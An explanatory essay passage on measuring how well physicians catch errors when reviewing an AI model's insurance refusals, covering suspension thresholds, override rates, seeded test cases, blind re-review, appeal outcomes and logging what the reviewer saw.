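The EU's AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system under certain risk conditions, as Yorke notes, but each organisation has to decide who can order the suspension. One sensible approach is to let any reviewer pause the model for one type of case, such as refusals that rest on scanned letters, and give a named manager a day to confirm the pause or lift it with written reasons. That manager's targets should not depend on how many cases the office closes. During the pause, staff should search past refusals for the same fault, because the patients affected are still without their drugs.

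A numerical threshold for suspending the model makes repeated errors harder to explain away. Suppose the insurer accepts an error rate of 2% among the randomly checked refusals and suspends the model if a senior physician confirms at least six errors in a month's 100 checks. If she catches every error, a model with a true error rate of 2% would be suspended by chance in about 1.6% of months, and one with a fault that raises the rate to 10% would be suspended in 94% of months. If she catches only 40% of the errors, the faulty model would be suspended in just 21% of months. The insurer therefore also has to test how reliably the physician catches errors.

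### What an override rate hides

The simplest statistic about a reviewer is how often she overrides the model. In the 1,000-case calculation this is 8.5%, and fewer than half of the overrides are right. Very different reviewers could have the same rate:

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals overridden (of 100) | Right refusals overridden (of 900) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician in the example | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
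| Someone who overrides only errors | 85 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Someone who picks cases at random | 8.5 | 76.5 | 8.5% |

An override rate of zero over thousands of cases would be a warning sign, and so would a sudden change. Otherwise, the rate is almost useless for judging accuracy. A colleague can estimate the false override rate fairly well by rechecking all 85 overrides and finding the 45 mistaken ones. The 60 missed errors are harder to count because they are among the 915 refusals that the physician upheld.

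### Seeded cases

Airports use a technique called threat image projection to measure how often screeners miss threats. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag as usual. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software records a miss. Supervisors know how many threats the software inserted, so they can calculate a detection rate.

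An insurer can seed its review queue in a similar way:

1. Staff take a closed case in which the patient clearly qualified, and experts confirm the answer independently.
2. They attach a wrongful refusal with a plausible rationale, preferably one that the model really produced.
3. Software places it among the day's refusals and records what the physician does.
4. The software intercepts her verdict before any letter goes out, and she then learns the right answer.

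The number of seeded errors needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a detection rate d and a margin of error m, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m².

Estimating a rate near 40% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 92 seeded errors, and halving the margin takes about 369. If the insurer adds one seeded error a day to a physician's 35 checks, it needs 92 working days to reach 92. A team of ten would get there in about nine days, but the estimate would apply only to the team as a whole. With nine seeded errors each, the margin for an individual physician is 32 points, which is too wide to rank her against her colleagues.

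Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment flagged contradictions much more often than omissions, so an insurer that seeds mostly contradictions will overestimate how well its physicians catch real errors. To measure separately how often they catch omissions, it needs about 92 seeded omissions. It also needs to seed some correct refusals, or its physicians may learn to override any case that looks like a test.

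Seeding changes what it measures, because it makes errors more common. One seeded error in 35 cases hardly matters if 10% of refusals are already wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it almost quadruples the number of errors the physician meets, which may keep her more alert. The measured rate may then overstate what she would catch without seeding.

### Objections to seeding

Seeded cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real patients' cases. Reviewing 92 of them at 12 minutes each takes about 18 hours, which costs roughly 2,200 dollars at the earlier rate of 120 dollars an hour. Preparing them adds to that. If an error costs 1,500 dollars, the reviewing time pays for itself once the results help the insurer prevent two errors. Seeding is harder to justify in a small office that makes a few dozen decisions a month, because the office would need years to collect enough answers.

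Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A seeded file might have odd dates or an unusually tidy record, and colleagues who receive the same one will talk about it. Real errors from earlier audits are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, and the insurer can retire each case after a few uses. It can also occasionally ask physicians to guess which cases were seeded. If they guess better than chance, the measured detection rate is probably too high. The insurer should still tell physicians that some cases are seeded, because it depends on them to report problems and secret tests could damage their trust.

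The objection that experts disagree on some cases is harder to answer. An insurer can restrict its seeds to cases on which experts agree, but this leaves out the hardest decisions. In the study of remote patient monitoring, seeds chosen this way would have represented fewer than half of the readings. For the other cases, the insurer can measure how consistently its physicians decide, and should report this separately from the detection rate.

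### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second physician judges a sample of closed cases without seeing the model's output or the first physician's verdict. Unlike seeding, this uses the model's real errors. But the second physician will miss some of them too, so counting the errors she finds underestimates the total.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate what share of errors each one catches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two incomplete catches. Suppose two physicians judge the same 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. Each finds 40 of the wrong ones, and a third physician confirms them to exclude false overrides. If the two find errors independently, 16 will be on both lists. The first physician has therefore caught 16 of the 40 errors the second found, or 40%, which matches her true detection rate.

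Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 50 of the errors are plain from the first few pages, and each physician finds 80% of those. The other 50 depend on faint letters that neither physician reads. Each physician again finds 40 errors, but now 32 are on both lists, so the same calculation gives a detection rate of 80%, twice the true figure. Seeded cases avoid this problem because the insurer knows how many errors it planted, but planted errors may not resemble real ones. The insurer can therefore use each method to check the other.

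### Appeals and other later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, but usually for only some cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that US insurers running private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every successful appeal corrected an error and all the other denials were right, about 10% of denials were wrong. If the denials nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 80% were wrong. We can't tell from the appeals which figure is closer to the truth.

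The complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so successful appeals amount to fewer than one in 500 denials. Social media posts have misreported the 90% figure as the error rate of the company's algorithm.

The result of an appeal also depends on who hears it. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor reversed the refusal seven months after the test. An audit that stopped at the first appeal would have counted the refusal as correct.

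An insurer can avoid the bias of checking only the refusals that patients appeal by also sending 200 randomly chosen uncontested refusals to an outside physician each year. If 10% of uncontested refusals are wrong, a sample of that size can estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. The insurer needs a separate random sample of approvals to estimate how many of those are mistaken.

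### Records of what the reviewer saw

When one of these tests exposes a missed error, the insurer needs to find out how it happened, and a log entry of "upheld" isn't enough for that. The insurer should store the score, rationale and excerpts exactly as they appeared on the physician's screen, together with the model's version, the pages she opened, her first judgement and her reasons. Running the model again later is no substitute, because its output may differ. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times, 5.4% of the questions received more than one label.

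For the psoriasis refusal, such a record would show which of three explanations is right. If the physician never opened page 31, she needs more time or a notice that the model couldn't read it. If she opened it but couldn't read it, the insurer should have asked for a better copy. If she read it and still upheld the refusal, that suggests she deferred to the model or understood the rule differently.

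According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which measured their speed but not their accuracy. Page logs could also measure the wrong thing. A physician can open a page without reading it, and physicians who know that managers count page views will click through the file. The logs are more useful for explaining errors that other tests have already found than for judging how hard somebody works.
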